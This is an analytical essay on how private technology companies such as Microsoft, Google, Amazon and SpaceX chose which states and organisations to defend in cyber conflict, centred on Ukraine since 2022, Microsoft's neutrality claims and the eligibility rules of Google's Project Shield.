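# Private technology companies and the choice of which states to defend in cyber conflict

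## How companies came to decide who was defended

When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it attacked the country's computer networks as well as its territory. Foreign technology companies, most of them American, did much of the work of defending those networks. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, SpaceX and others decided which Ukrainian organisations to help, what those organisations could do with the help, and how long to pay for it. *Building the digital front line* (Schroeder, 2025) found that in the early months the companies mostly acted without a request from an allied government and without payment from Ukraine. In 2026 two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, faced a similar choice. Both had models that could find and exploit software flaws, and they had to decide who would use them first.

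The decision fell to companies because they own most of the means of cyber defence. States seldom own the software on their ministries' computers, the large data centres, the satellites, or the records of past attacks that help defenders recognise new ones. *A Parallel Terrain*, published a year into the war in Ukraine by DFRLab, part of the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, describes how Russia attacks both against and through infrastructure that is largely privately owned, and how Ukraine defends it in cooperation with the owners.

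Ukraine depended on such firms even more than the United States would have. Brooks, in *What America Learned from Cyber War in Ukraine*, points out that the American military has a defence industry that builds to order, while Ukraine more often buys ordinary commercial products for government and security work. Microsoft had run an office in Ukraine since 2003 and Google since 2006. While selling their products there, they met the officials and engineers they would deal with in 2022.

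Governments also helped, and US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, had a team in Ukraine for about 70 days that winter. The team searched important networks for weaknesses, and the Ukrainians fixed the ones it found. It left before the invasion, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes the departure of American, British and Canadian cyber staff as abrupt. Companies, however, could keep updating software or hosting data from another continent. They might also see more than a government could, because each large firm monitors its own part of the network and together they cover much of it.

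### The forms of help

Moving data to foreign cloud servers protects it from missiles as well as from hackers. "The cloud" means computers that a company runs in its own data centres and rents out over the internet, so a ministry that keeps its registers there can still open them if its building is destroyed. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has published a detailed account of its work for Ukraine. Its staff met Ukrainian officials on the day of the invasion, a Thursday, to discuss sending in Snowballs, which are rugged devices for storing and carrying large amounts of data. The devices reached Kraków by Saturday morning and Ukraine by early Sunday. In the war's fourth month, the company put the amount of data moved at more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes), from 42 government bodies, 24 universities and dozens of private firms. PrivatBank, which serves 40% of the population, moved 270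 applications off 3,500 servers in Ukraine in under 45 days.

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their tools and their targets that lets defenders detect or block an attack. Companies collect it through the software they sell. Security programs send back data on what they encounter, so a firm whose programs run on most of a country's machines can watch an attack spread. Chatham House singles out Microsoft and the security firm ESET, whose products were widely used on Ukrainian networks. Both passed what they saw to the Ukrainian authorities. They also built defences against new malware into their products, which protected customers elsewhere too, and they could sometimes neutralise new malware far faster than an army can counter a new weapon.

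A distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack floods a website or network with traffic from many machines until it stops responding. A company can protect a site by routing its traffic through a much larger network that absorbs the flood, discards the hostile traffic and lets ordinary visitors through. Google provides this protection for Ukrainian government websites and for embassies. According to Brooks, attackers took down government sites this way in 2014, when Ukraine lacked even the basic tools to stop them.

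Satellite internet keeps people connected when cables and phone masts fail. An hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, hackers knocked out service from Viasat, an American satellite company that the Ukrainian military used. Analysts still dispute how badly this hurt the military. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, soon supplied most of the military's connections. SpaceX had not designed Starlink for war, but its many satellites make it hard to jam, each terminal's narrow beam makes the user hard to locate, and the terminals are small enough to carry.

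### Ukraine's cloud law

Ukraine had to change its law before any company could take a ministry's files abroad, because government bodies and some private firms were required to keep certain data on servers inside the country. Security experts had been urging the government to move its most important data out, since Russian forces could destroy or capture a server in Ukraine. Brooks reports that Russian fire destroyed one of the main government data servers within days of the invasion.

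Accounts differ on when parliament lifted the ban, probably because there were two laws. AWS puts the vote a week before the invasion and Schroeder gives roughly the same date, while Brooks says parliament changed the law after the war had begun. Parliament adopted the Law on Cloud Services, bill 2655, about a week before the invasion, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*. The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky signs law on cloud services* reports that President Zelensky signed it only in mid-March. A second law, no. 7152, then stated explicitly that state bodies could use cloud servers abroad. Parliament (the Verkhovna Rada) announced this law on 18 March in *Ukraine strengthens its cybersecurity under the martial law* (2022). BRDO, the policy office that drafted it with the digital ministry, explained that it covered both state information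 and backup copies.

The February law began as a peacetime reform. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2021) described it as high on parliament's agenda in December 2021, with hopes of a vote before the new year, and the digital ministry presented it as a way to reduce corruption and speed up innovation in government. Amazon's storage devices were in Ukraine on 27 February, about two weeks before the president signed the law. Parliament had already signalled its approval by voting for the law, but much of the formal permission came after the devices arrived.

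Ukraine first allowed state registers to be kept in foreign data centres as an emergency measure. In February 2025 the government adopted rules that let them stay there after the war ends. According to Asters' *New Regulation of Cloud and Data Center Services in Ukraine*, the rules include requirements for the companies that provide the service and a model contract for the public bodies that buy it.

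### Fedorov's requests

Mykhailo Fedorov, then 31, a deputy prime minister and the minister for digital transformation, made most of Ukraine's requests. He had a background in digital marketing and had run Zelensky's online election campaign. Six months before the invasion, he had toured Silicon Valley to build relations with the large technology firms, so many already knew him when he wrote to them in February.

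In roughly the first month of the war, Fedorov's ministry sent more than 4,000 requests to companies, governments and other organisations, and he personally signed each one. Zakrzewski (2022), who interviewed him for the *Washington Post*, put the number of technology companies contacted at roughly 500. Fedorov could not remember whether he had written to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, before it announced that it was supplying Ukraine.

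Fedorov wanted companies to help Ukraine. He also wanted them to leave Russia, a campaign his officials called a "digital blockade". The Japan Times (2022) lists Apple, Google, Netflix, Intel and PayPal among those he pressed. He posted his letters on social media with some of the replies, according to *Twitter is part of our war effort*, a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline. He addressed chief executives by name, telling Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in a post quoted by TIME, "while you create Metaverse—Russia ruins real life in Ukraine!" Between March 2022 and July 2024, by Schroeder's count, he published 52 requests to particular companies, in addition to his earlier appeal to Elon Musk for Starlink terminals. He thanked the firms that gave and named those whose business he thought harmful. Volunteers, who Fedorov claimed numbered about 300,000, added to the pressure, and many singled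 out Western firms still trading in Russia, according to GigaLaw's *Ukraine Forms 'Internet Army' to Pressure Western Companies in Russia*.

The Chinese drone maker DJI answered within hours and offered to try blocking drone flights across Ukraine through geofencing, which switches a service on or off depending on the device's location. PayPal began to let Ukrainians receive payments only after several private discussions as well as the public posts. It is hard to know how much the posts achieved by themselves, and the BBC's interviewer thought it impossible. One technology executive told Schroeder that the posts played on the rivalry between firms, which tried to give more than one another. The call to cut off Russia met with more resistance. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, an internet freedom group, objected that it would leave Russians with nothing but state propaganda.

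Fedorov could shame companies but had no power to compel them. He has since become defence minister, in January 2026, as UNITED24 Media reported in *Ukraine's New Defense Minister Is the Mind Behind the Country's Digital Transformation*.

### What moved the companies

Schroeder's study, which the Atlantic Council published in November 2025, is the fullest account of why companies agreed to help Ukraine. She drew on public sources, confidential interviews with executives of technology companies active in Ukraine, and roundtables with industry, civil society and officials from several governments. The interviews she cites took place between March 2024 and July 2025. She identifies two factors that encouraged companies to help and two that discouraged them, and examines what Ukraine and its allies did to strengthen or weaken each.

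Nearly everyone she interviewed from the private sector stressed the moral clarity of the war. Russia had plainly attacked, and the public in the companies' home countries agreed. In a March 2022 Monmouth University poll, 89% of Americans called Russia's actions unjustified. One executive called Ukraine "the easiest of all scenarios I could imagine" for a company wanting to help. Moral clarity also helped the firms staff the work, which required scarce specialists, many of whom disliked working for any government, let alone an army. For a while, belief in the cause overcame both their reluctance and the risk of burnout, and Fedorov's campaign built on that belief.

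Schroeder's term "business alignment" covers several kinds of advantage. Many companies had staff and customers in Ukraine whom they felt bound to protect. They had less to lose in Russia, where the state had seized Google's bank accounts. A Georgetown University count of 18 US technology companies that gave Ukraine substantial help found none with significant economic ties to Russia. Some companies won contracts paid for by Ukraine or an allied government. Others gained knowledge they could sell. One executive said that access to Russian methods was "a gold mine" for a threat intelligence firm. Products that had worked in Ukraine were easier to sell to other governments, and companies with a poor public image, such as Clearview AI, received good press.

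Ukraine had been making itself a better customer for years. Ukrainian officials estimated that the share of pirated or unsupported software on the country's networks fell from more than 80% in 2014 to 20% in 2020, after reforms that included an open procurement platform. Schroeder reports that companies that had refused to start programmes there, citing corruption, have since started them.

The first problem was coordination. Companies without contacts in Kyiv did not know which office to call. Ukrainian agencies, under attack, sent the same request to several firms in the hope that one would answer, so some firms spent time on tools that nobody used. Fedorov's deputy, Alex Bornyakov, has described those early days as chaos. Problems persisted after that, and dozens of company representatives told Schroeder that they could not see clearly whether their help had worked. Companies that already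 had a relationship with Ukraine found all of this easier, and some still prefer to deal with the Ukrainian government directly, although allied governments and a non-profit group have since set up bodies to match offers to needs.

Companies' fear of retaliation depended on what they supplied and where. Schroeder ranks the help by increasing risk, from humanitarian aid, through protection of critical infrastructure and support for government, to military use. Work that required people or equipment in Ukraine was the most dangerous, and most companies were unwilling or unable to do it alone. Russian hacking deterred them less than one might expect. "We were already targeted on a daily basis," one executive said. Companies wanted Western governments to draw a clearer line between civilian help and help that would make them lawful targets, and to provide insurance and transport for work inside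 the country.

This account rests largely on what the companies that helped say about themselves. Schroeder openly sets out to present the private sector's perspective. She interviewed executives of firms active in Ukraine, but not of companies that ignored Fedorov's letters. The executives spoke at least two years after the event, under a promise of anonymity, and they have an obvious reason to emphasize conscience over sales when explaining why they helped.

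Moral clarity also cannot explain why some Western companies gave a great deal and others very little, since they were all looking at the same war. Their staff, customers and contracts did differ, and Schroeder herself concludes that the most consistent contributors were companies that were already active in Ukraine or whose services protected their own people and customers. Business interest is therefore the better guide to who helped and for how long, even if the executives named it second.

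### Four decisions

Whatever its motives, a company that helps a country at war has to decide whom to serve, what its services can be used for, who pays, and when to stop. Companies have faced these four decisions in every case from Ukraine to the AI models of 2026, and have often made them in a different order or made one without realizing it.

Companies that chose to defend Ukraine over Russia also had to choose whom to defend within Ukraine. The candidates included ministries, the army, power companies, banks and schools, and no firm had enough specialists for all of them. The choice depended partly on the companies' existing customer lists, which favoured organisations that had bought from them before.

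The same service can help both civilians and soldiers, which raises the question of how it will be used. In the first days of the war, Google turned off the live traffic display for Ukraine in Google Maps. Researchers in California had reportedly used traffic data and radar images to spot the Russian advance before any official announcement. Crowded roads on the map could also have shown Russian forces where civilians were fleeing. An internal task force at Google handled such decisions and checked the company's products for ones that might do harm.

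Much of the help in 2022 was free, so payment was easy to postpone. Chatham House observed that Microsoft, Google and Amazon could write off the expense but smaller firms could not do so for years. It added that even the large companies issued occasional reminders of how much they had given. At Schroeder's later roundtables, company representatives from the United States and Europe said they could not continue indefinitely without government money.

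Few companies seem to have thought about stopping when they began defending Ukraine. Chatham House advises companies to agree in advance what they will do if a commitment lasts longer and costs more than expected, because leaving in the middle of a war would damage their reputation. It also judges that losing one major company might hurt Ukraine as much as losing a major government from the coalition that supports it.

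## Microsoft in Ukraine and its claim to be neutral

Five years before it helped Ukraine against Russian hackers, Microsoft proposed that technology companies be neutral. Its president, Brad Smith, made this proposal and a separate one for governments on 14 February 2017 at the RSA Conference, a security industry meeting in San Francisco. He set out both at length in *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017).

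The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in wartime, but Smith argued that states had begun to hack civilians in peacetime, as North Korea had done to Sony in 2014. He proposed a treaty, a "Digital Geneva Convention", under which governments would stop attacking private companies and critical infrastructure. They would also report software vulnerabilities to the software's makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. An independent body, which Smith compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and publish its evidence against particular states.

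Smith told the conference that the technology industry needed to become "a trusted and neutral digital Switzerland", Fortune (2017) reported. In the written version, he promised that companies would protect customers wherever they were and would not help anyone attack them, a policy he called "100 percent defense and zero percent offense". They would also supply software patches to every user, whoever the attacker was. His argument was partly commercial, since he said that every government, whatever its politics, needs technology it can trust and that the industry had to keep the world's trust. That November, he told an audience at the UN in Geneva that the companies' emergency teams were like a "cyber Red Cross" that combatants should leave alone, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft's Smith adds 'cyber Red Cross' to his 'digital Geneva Convention' call*.

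The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argued in *Searching for that neutral digital Switzerland* (2017) that these ideas deserved more critical discussion than they had received. It took Smith to mean that firms would look out for their customers whatever governments demanded. Smith had limited his treaty to peacetime but set no such limit on the companies' promise. In his written proposal, he did not explain what a neutral company should do when one customer invades another.

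In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft, turned part of the proposal into a joint pledge, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to try to protect all their customers from cyberattacks, "whether an individual, organization or government", wherever the customer was and whatever the attacker's motive. The text does not use the word "neutral".

The signatories' promise about attacks is narrower than Smith's. They will not help governments launch cyberattacks against "innocent citizens and enterprises", which leaves them free to help with an attack on an army or a gang of hackers. A press release carried by PR Newswire (2018) omitted this limit and described the companies as refusing to help governments launch any cyberattacks. The limit appears in both the accord and the announcement on the group's website, *Signing pledge to fight cyberattacks, 34 leading companies promise equal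 protection*.

Smith's promise and the accord both concern customers. A company can protect every customer equally and still decide which governments to accept as customers, or which of them to give extra help for free.

### What Microsoft gave Ukraine

Microsoft was helping Ukraine's government before the invasion. In January 2022 its Threat Intelligence Center found wiper malware, which destroys data on infected computers, in more than a dozen Ukrainian networks. The company alerted the government, published its findings and set up a secure line to Ukraine's main cyber officials, as it recounted in *An overview of Russia's cyberattack activity in Ukraine* (2022).

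On 23 February, several hours before the first missiles, the centre's analysts detected a new wiper, which they named FoxBlade. The attackers had launched it against 19 government bodies and critical infrastructure operators. Microsoft traced it to the Russian military intelligence group behind NotPetya, the malware that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017. The company told the Ukrainian government immediately and advised it on how to stop the attack. Within three hours, Microsoft had written signatures for FoxBlade, the patterns security software uses to recognise malicious programs, and added them to Defender, its anti-malware service.

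On 28 February, Smith explained Microsoft's position in *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine*. He wrote that Microsoft was "a company and not a government or a country" and therefore needed to work closely with governments. He justified its work partly as protecting civilians, saying that attacks on Ukrainian banks, farms, emergency services and aid groups raised serious concerns under the Geneva Convention. He also described one of Microsoft's main responsibilities as helping "to defend governments and countries from cyberattacks", and disclosed that it was giving Ukraine threat intelligence about attacks on military institutions and manufacturers. Microsoft was also sharing information with NATO and American officials in Washington. Smith called the invasion unlawful and unjustified.

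Much of the aid was cloud services. After parliament voted to let government data leave the country, Microsoft worked with the digital ministry and more than 90 technology officials across the government to move it to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft reported in *Defending Ukraine* (June 2022) that the transfer took ten weeks. By then it had committed $107 million of free services, which reached 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned firms. Its total aid was $239 million, including support for businesses, non-profit groups and refugees.

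Microsoft also helped to protect the computers that stayed in Ukraine. It used technology from RiskIQ, a firm it had bought, to map the devices that organisations exposed to the internet and find those missing a security patch. It gave the results to the Ukrainian government free of charge, and Ukrainian technicians used them to decide what to fix. Microsoft's analysts also noticed that a Defender feature called controlled folder access, which stops unapproved programs from altering protected files, would make the Russian wipers less effective. An organisation's own administrators would normally have to switch it on, which was slow and could be dangerous in a war. The government therefore used special legal measures to authorise Microsoft to switch it on remotely, on devices throughout the government and across the country, an authority that few suppliers ever get over a state's computers.

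The aid has continued since. In November 2022 Smith joined Fedorov in Lisbon to announce that the free services would be extended through 2023. This added about $100 million and brought the total to more than $400 million, according to *Extending our vital technology support for Ukraine* (2022). In June 2026, at a conference in Gdańsk on rebuilding Ukraine, Microsoft (2026) promised free cloud services to government bodies, schools and regional authorities until the end of 2027, and put its total support since 2022 at more than $700 million.

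Microsoft's support has slowed since the end of 2023, on these round figures, with about $400 million committed for the period up to then and about $300 million added since. Microsoft valued this support itself, and the totals include cloud services that probably cost it less to provide than it would charge a customer. Both announcements set an end date, so Ukraine at least knew how long it could count on the free service.

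### The June 2022 study and its critics

Microsoft was also one of the main sources of public information about how well Ukraine's defences were working. In its April 2022 report, it counted 37 destructive incidents between 23 February and 8 April, 22 of them in the first week. More than 40% of the attacks targeted critical infrastructure organisations, and 32% targeted national, regional or city government. By June it had seen attackers use eight malware programs against 48 Ukrainian agencies and companies. In his foreword to the June study, Smith described Ukraine's cyber defences as stronger, so far, than Russia's attacks.

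The study's best-known figure, a 29% success rate, covers Russian attempts to break into 128 organisations in 42 countries outside Ukraine, mostly to spy on governments and groups that might be helping Ukraine. The United States accounted for 12% of these attempts and Poland, through which most of the aid passed, for 8%. In a quarter of the successful intrusions, Microsoft confirmed that the hackers had taken data. The Associated Press (2022) made clear that the rate applied to Ukraine's allies. CyberScoop, in *Cybersecurity experts question Microsoft's Ukraine report*, wrongly applied it to Ukraine itself, which would mean Microsoft had found that Ukraine's defences stopped about seven attacks in ten.

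Microsoft, which sells cloud services, used the figures to argue for moving to the cloud. Most of the victims outside Ukraine kept their data on their own servers, where Microsoft sees less, so it warned that the 29% probably understated Russia's success. It had detected no Russian intrusions in Estonia, which it described as having adopted cloud services, while Latvia and Lithuania together accounted for 14% of the total. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of the cloud from other differences between them.

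A dozen security specialists and scholars told CyberScoop that the study lacked the evidence to support its claims. Christopher Paul of RAND, an American research institute, called its source citations "thin to nonexistent". Michael van Landingham, a former Russia analyst at the CIA, could not tell how Microsoft had arrived at the 29% or how much Russian activity it might have missed. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade thought the company had turned technical research into lobbying. His employer, SentinelOne, competes with Microsoft's security business.

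The critics objected most to Microsoft's claim in June that the Russian military had "combined cyber and conventional weapons" in assaulting a nuclear power plant. Microsoft's evidence was that a Russian group was moving from machine to machine inside the nuclear power company's network on 2 March, and that Russian troops attacked and occupied the company's largest plant the next day. Thomas Rid of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the intruders were in the company's network rather than the plant, and that moving through a network is not using a weapon.

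Microsoft had been more careful in April, when it listed the same two events but wrote that it was "unclear" whether Russia's hackers and soldiers were coordinating or just pursuing the same priorities separately. It cited only the April report for its firmer claim in June. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company stood by its findings and had written for policymakers and others without a technical background. That may explain why the study contained so little technical detail, but not why Microsoft became more certain.

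Even Rid had the highest respect for the work of Microsoft's threat analysts, and there is little reason to doubt that they saw the attacks they counted. The claim that defence was beating attack was the most useful one to Microsoft as a seller of cyber defence, and it is harder to accept because outsiders could not know what the company had missed.

### Refusing to attack and serving both sides

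In law, a neutral state is one that stays out of a war. A company that calls itself neutral could mean that it refuses to help either side attack, gives both sides the same service, or applies the same rules to everyone. It can do one of these without doing the others.

Microsoft appears to have kept its promise not to attack. The help it has described was storing data, detecting malware and closing security holes. It has also seized internet domains from state-backed hackers, which is more aggressive, but it did so through the courts. Smith was already presenting such seizures as a defence of customers in 2017.

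The promise, however, covers only cyberattacks. According to Microsoft's own study, the move to the cloud helped sustain Ukraine's military operations as well as its civil ones. In 2026 Fedorov, as defence minister, thanked the company for cloud infrastructure that supported "essential government and security operations". Keeping an army's computers running helps it continue fighting, and Microsoft's promises of 2017 and 2018 do not rule out such help.

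Microsoft did not give both sides the same service and does not seem to have tried to. Defender updates reached customers everywhere, but the free cloud services, the map of vulnerable devices and the secure line to officials went only to Ukraine's side. In March 2022 Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia, and that summer it received a Ukrainian state award for companies that had left the Russian market, according to the digital ministry's announcement *Microsoft will provide $100 million in technological aid to Ukraine*. In his foreword to the June study, Smith credited Ukraine's cyber defence to a coalition of countries, companies and non-governmental groups. The Red Cross offers help on both sides of a front line, so it is a poor comparison for a company working within one side's coalition.

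On 4 June 2025, Smith announced Microsoft's European Security Program in Berlin, which offers free protection to a fixed list of governments. The program is open to all 27 members of the European Union, the countries in the process of joining, the members of the European Free Trade Association, the United Kingdom, Monaco and the Vatican. The technology journalist Jeffrey Burt names Ukraine, Turkey, Albania and Montenegro among the countries waiting to join the Union, and Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland as the members of the free trade group. Russia and Belarus are in none of these groups.

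Microsoft gives participating governments threat intelligence prepared with the help of AI and tailored to each country, in real time where possible. They also get data on criminal networks, briefings on foreign influence campaigns and a named contact at the company. Microsoft offers them priority notice of its security communications, including advice on fixing vulnerabilities. Microsoft can still keep Smith's promise of patches for every user, but some governments may learn sooner than others what they need to fix.

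The Record, a cybersecurity news site, observed in *Microsoft makes a 'proactive investment' in EU cybersecurity* that the offer mirrored what the United States government already received, and that Microsoft gave no details of the AI features it advertised. Microsoft's older Government Security Program shares confidential security information with governments worldwide, so those outside Europe still get some help. But an African or Asian government facing the same Russian or Chinese hackers cannot join the European programme, while European governments qualify whether or not they are under attack.

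### The same rules for allies

If Microsoft defends any customer that comes under attack, its rule can be impartial even though most of its help in this war will go to Ukraine, the country Russia invaded. This is probably the best argument for calling Microsoft neutral. The same rule would also require it to warn a Russian ministry still using its software about a Ukrainian or American intrusion, since the signatories of the Tech Accord promised to protect government customers wherever they are.

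Microsoft's legal record does not show whether it is neutral. Since 2016 it has brought seven legal actions against state-backed hackers, and in describing them it names Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Those states may simply attack its customers most often. Microsoft has also faced two more revealing cases, one in which the United States put pressure on a customer and one in which the customer was a close American ally.

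The first concerned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). President Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025, accusing the court of illegal and unfounded actions against the United States and Israel. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account, and he moved to a Swiss provider. Smith denied that Microsoft had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

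Microsoft's denial that it had suspended services to the ICC was narrower than it may have sounded, because the reports were about one man's account. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* and the company itself both treated the loss of that account as a fact. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", without specifying in that sentence who had disconnected him.

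British MPs returned to the matter on 10 February 2026, when Hugh Milward of Microsoft told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the court, not Microsoft, had made the decision. Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in what the committee had been told about the company's dealings with the court, and asked for the record to be corrected, according to *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary on the news site Briefly. The company still maintained that the court decided which of its own users had access.

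Whoever closed the account, Khan lost it after the United States put him on a sanctions list. Microsoft has to obey American sanctions, so it cannot keep the promise that the Internet Governance Project understood Smith to have made, to look out for its customers regardless of what governments demand. Shortly before the email dispute became public, Smith made a more modest pledge to Europeans. Fortune reported that he said Microsoft would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe. This pledge would probably not have helped Khan, because a sanction on one official is much narrower than such an order.

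The other case concerned how Israel's defence ministry, a Microsoft customer, used the company's services. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In a September 2025 update on a review of whether the ministry had broken that rule, Microsoft (2025) reported finding evidence that supported some of the allegations. It relied on its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and did not look at the ministry's stored data because it does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation.

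Limits on how customers use Microsoft's services are hard to enforce because the company has ruled out reading the files that would show what customers are doing. It can see roughly how much storage a customer buys and what its own staff have written about the account, but it depends heavily on journalists, employees or victims to alert it to misuse.

Some lawyers and human rights groups thought Microsoft had done far too little. On 2 December 2025 a coalition of them wrote to Smith and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, about the company's "past and continued provision of services" to Israel, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. The letter, which the Abolitionist Law Center published as *Microsoft Corporation Provided with Notice of Exposure to Liability* (2025), warned that the company and its officers could face civil and criminal liability in American, European and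 international courts. The signatories, campaigners with a clear position on the war, wanted Microsoft to stop supplying everything they alleged Israel was using unlawfully and to compensate those harmed.

Microsoft investigated a close American ally under a rule it applies to every customer, which is some evidence of impartiality. But the rule restricts what customers may do to civilians, and Microsoft can still supply a defence ministry at war, as it has in Israel and Ukraine.

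## Google's Project Shield: who qualifies for free protection

Google's Project Shield protects websites against DDoS attacks for free. Google has mostly chosen whom to protect by the kind of website they run, whereas Microsoft offers its free European programme to a list of countries. Google started Project Shield in 2013 with news and human rights sites in mind. When it opened the service to general applications in 2016, it turned governments away, but in 2022, a week into the invasion of Ukraine, it began to accept some of them.

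### How the service works

A browser finds a website by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical address. To join Project Shield, a site's owner changes the DNS entry to point to an address at Google and tells Google where the real server is. Visitors then connect to Google's servers, which fetch pages from the site and pass them on, an arrangement called a reverse proxy.

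Google filters the traffic in stages. Its load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic across many machines, accepts only web requests and discards everything else. Lerner and Perskaas (2025), in *How Project Shield helped defend against one of the largest DDoS attacks*, described how this was enough to protect KrebsOnSecurity, the site of the investigative journalist Brian Krebs, from an attack on 12 May 2025. The attacker sent about 585 million packets of data a second, more than 1,000 times the site's usual rate. The flood peaked above 6.3 terabits a second, and the worst of it lasted less than a minute. The load balancer dropped the packets because they were not web requests.

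A more careful attacker sends requests that look like an ordinary visitor's. Google answers many of these from a cache, its own store of copied pages, so they never reach the site's server. It measures the remaining traffic, slows down or bans machines that seem to be taking part in an attack, and uses machine learning to spot new patterns. Attackers can respond by requesting content the cache cannot supply. Howard (2025) announced extra limits on such requests in *Project Shield makes it easier to sign up*. Attackers can also try to bypass Google and flood the site's server. To prevent this, Google can attach a secret value to every request it forwards, and the site's owner can set the server to refuse any request without it.

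Project Shield places Google between a website and its readers. Google decides which sites may join, and can then examine or refuse any request to them. By default it also supplies the certificate that secures visitors' connections, so its servers can read requests before passing them on. According to Google's *Protecting your website from known vulnerabilities*, it blocks requests that try to exploit certain software flaws, including one from 2021 that let attackers run their own code on a victim's server. This requires Google to inspect what visitors send as well as how much. In 2016 Google promised to use the data it collected to study attacks and not for advertising, and to delete the raw data after two weeks, 9to5Google (2016) reported.

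The owner keeps control of the DNS entry and the server, and can leave at any time by changing the entry back. Google can also stop protecting a site. SecurityWeek noted that Google guaranteed neither uptime nor any level of protection when it opened the service in 2016. That year, an attack a tenth the size of the one in 2025 took Krebs's site down for four days, and the company then protecting him asked him to find another provider, so he moved to Project Shield.

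Nobody can use Project Shield to attack someone else. It acts only on traffic sent to the recipient's own site. The recipient can block visitors, but cannot direct Google's network at another target or reach the machines sending the attack traffic. The worst a badly chosen recipient could do is keep a harmful site online. Google therefore had an easier choice than a company whose AI model finds vulnerabilities, because that model's users can exploit the ones they find.

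### From newsrooms to ministries

Google presented Project Shield as a defence of free expression. In *Protecting the world's news from digital attack*, the 2016 post that opened the service to all news sites, the company said it wanted to "eliminate DDoS as a form of censorship". The service belonged to Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet that worked on geopolitical problems. Jigsaw's head, Jared Cohen, wrote that it would help people publish content "that some might find inconvenient" (quoted in Fortune, 2016). About a hundred sites had used the service by then.

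News, human rights and election monitoring sites could apply to Project Shield. CircleID's *Google Offers Free DDoS Protection for News Sites* (2016) reported that gaming sites, businesses and individual blogs could not. IBTimes UK's *Project Shield* reported that Google also excluded any site owned by a government or a political party. This exclusion made sense for a service against censorship, since governments do much of the censoring and have other ways to reach the public.

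Google soon made an exception for politicians. Fortune (2018) reported that in May 2018, ahead of that November's elections, Google offered the service to any political organisation or candidate in the United States. That year a DDoS attack had knocked a Tennessee county's election website offline during voting.

A training lesson for journalists, Google News Initiative's *Project Shield*, defined the categories in more detail after these changes:

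- A news site must regularly publish timely content, with attribution.
- A human rights site must belong to a non-profit "dedicated to one of the UN charters of human rights".
- An election site must provide polling locations, vote monitoring or results.
- Political organisations may qualify in some countries, subject to local law.

Google judged citizen journalism sites case by case. It has since extended eligibility to groups that defend the rights of marginalised people and to non-profits in the arts and sciences. In March 2025, Howard described both categories as recent.

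Applicants fill in a short form about their website and organisation. Google usually reviews it within a few hours but can take several working days, according to govindhtechnews' *Project Shield Offers Free DDoS Protection to More Companies* (2024). Reviewers can check much of what the definitions require by reading the site, but the definitions cannot settle every case. For example, Russia's state broadcaster RT regularly publishes timely news, but Google began blocking its YouTube channels across Europe on 1 March 2022. Google is very unlikely to have protected RT's website for free that week, even if it met the definition of a news site, so reviewers must have some discretion.

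On the day it blocked RT, Google was already protecting more than 150 Ukrainian websites, including local news services. Within three days, it had made the Ukrainian government eligible too. In *Google Cloud's security and resiliency measures for customers and partners*, Venables (2022), the head of security at Google Cloud, announced on 3 March that Google would now accept "certain public sector organizations, including government entities, facing urgent circumstances", so that people at risk could still find information about aid, shelter and evacuation. His examples were Ukrainian government websites, embassies worldwide and other governments close to the conflict.

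Google's Kent Walker announced the same change a day later in Google (2022), a running post on the company's response to the war. He reported DDoS attempts against Ukraine's foreign and interior ministries and against Liveuamap, which helps people find information. He listed the same governments as Venables but left out the general rule about urgent circumstances. Google had told Ukrainian officials that Project Shield was available to them, and encouraged eligible organisations to register.

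Google's figure of 150 protected sites in Ukraine dates from 1 March, before the company announced that governments could join, and Venables described those 150 as news and humanitarian organisations. Think with Google's *Ukraine* gave the number as over 100, in a passage otherwise almost identical to the 1 March post. Android Central's *Google is making the web safer with safety status, expanded 2-Step Verification* (2022) put the total at more than 200 by Google's developer conference in May, including government bodies, news outlets and others. If these counts are comparable, about 50 sites joined in the ten weeks after the rule changed. Google did not say how many of them belonged to the government.

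### Would another government qualify?

Neither Venables nor Walker defined "urgent circumstances", and the word "certain" left Google free to refuse a government that met the description. Venables's reason was that people in danger need information. By that reasoning, a government could qualify after an earthquake as well as during a war, regardless of who started the war. People in a Russian border town under shelling need evacuation notices too. Google clearly did not mean to include Russia and Belarus, although both are literally "governments in close proximity to the conflict". By 10 March it had paused most of its business in Russia, including new sign-ups for its cloud services.

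Google gave a different reason in a later post, *New ways we're supporting Ukraine*, saying that the Ukrainian government was "under near-constant digital attack". That would justify protecting an army's recruitment page, even though the page doesn't tell people where to find shelter, but not a government's website during a flood if no hacker had attacked it. Many governments could claim to be under constant digital attack, and Google has not offered free protection to all of them.

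It is unclear whether any government has joined because of a later war. In March 2023, *With political ‘hacktivism’ on the rise, Google launches Project Shield* (Greenberg, 2023) listed government sites among those to which Google was offering the service, but it focused mainly on sites with voting and election information. Google's posts about Project Shield in October 2024, March 2025 and June 2025 mention election bodies but do not name any government admitted because of a war. Google may protect governments without announcing it. In March 2022, it did not name the countries near Ukraine that it was willing to protect or report whether any had accepted.

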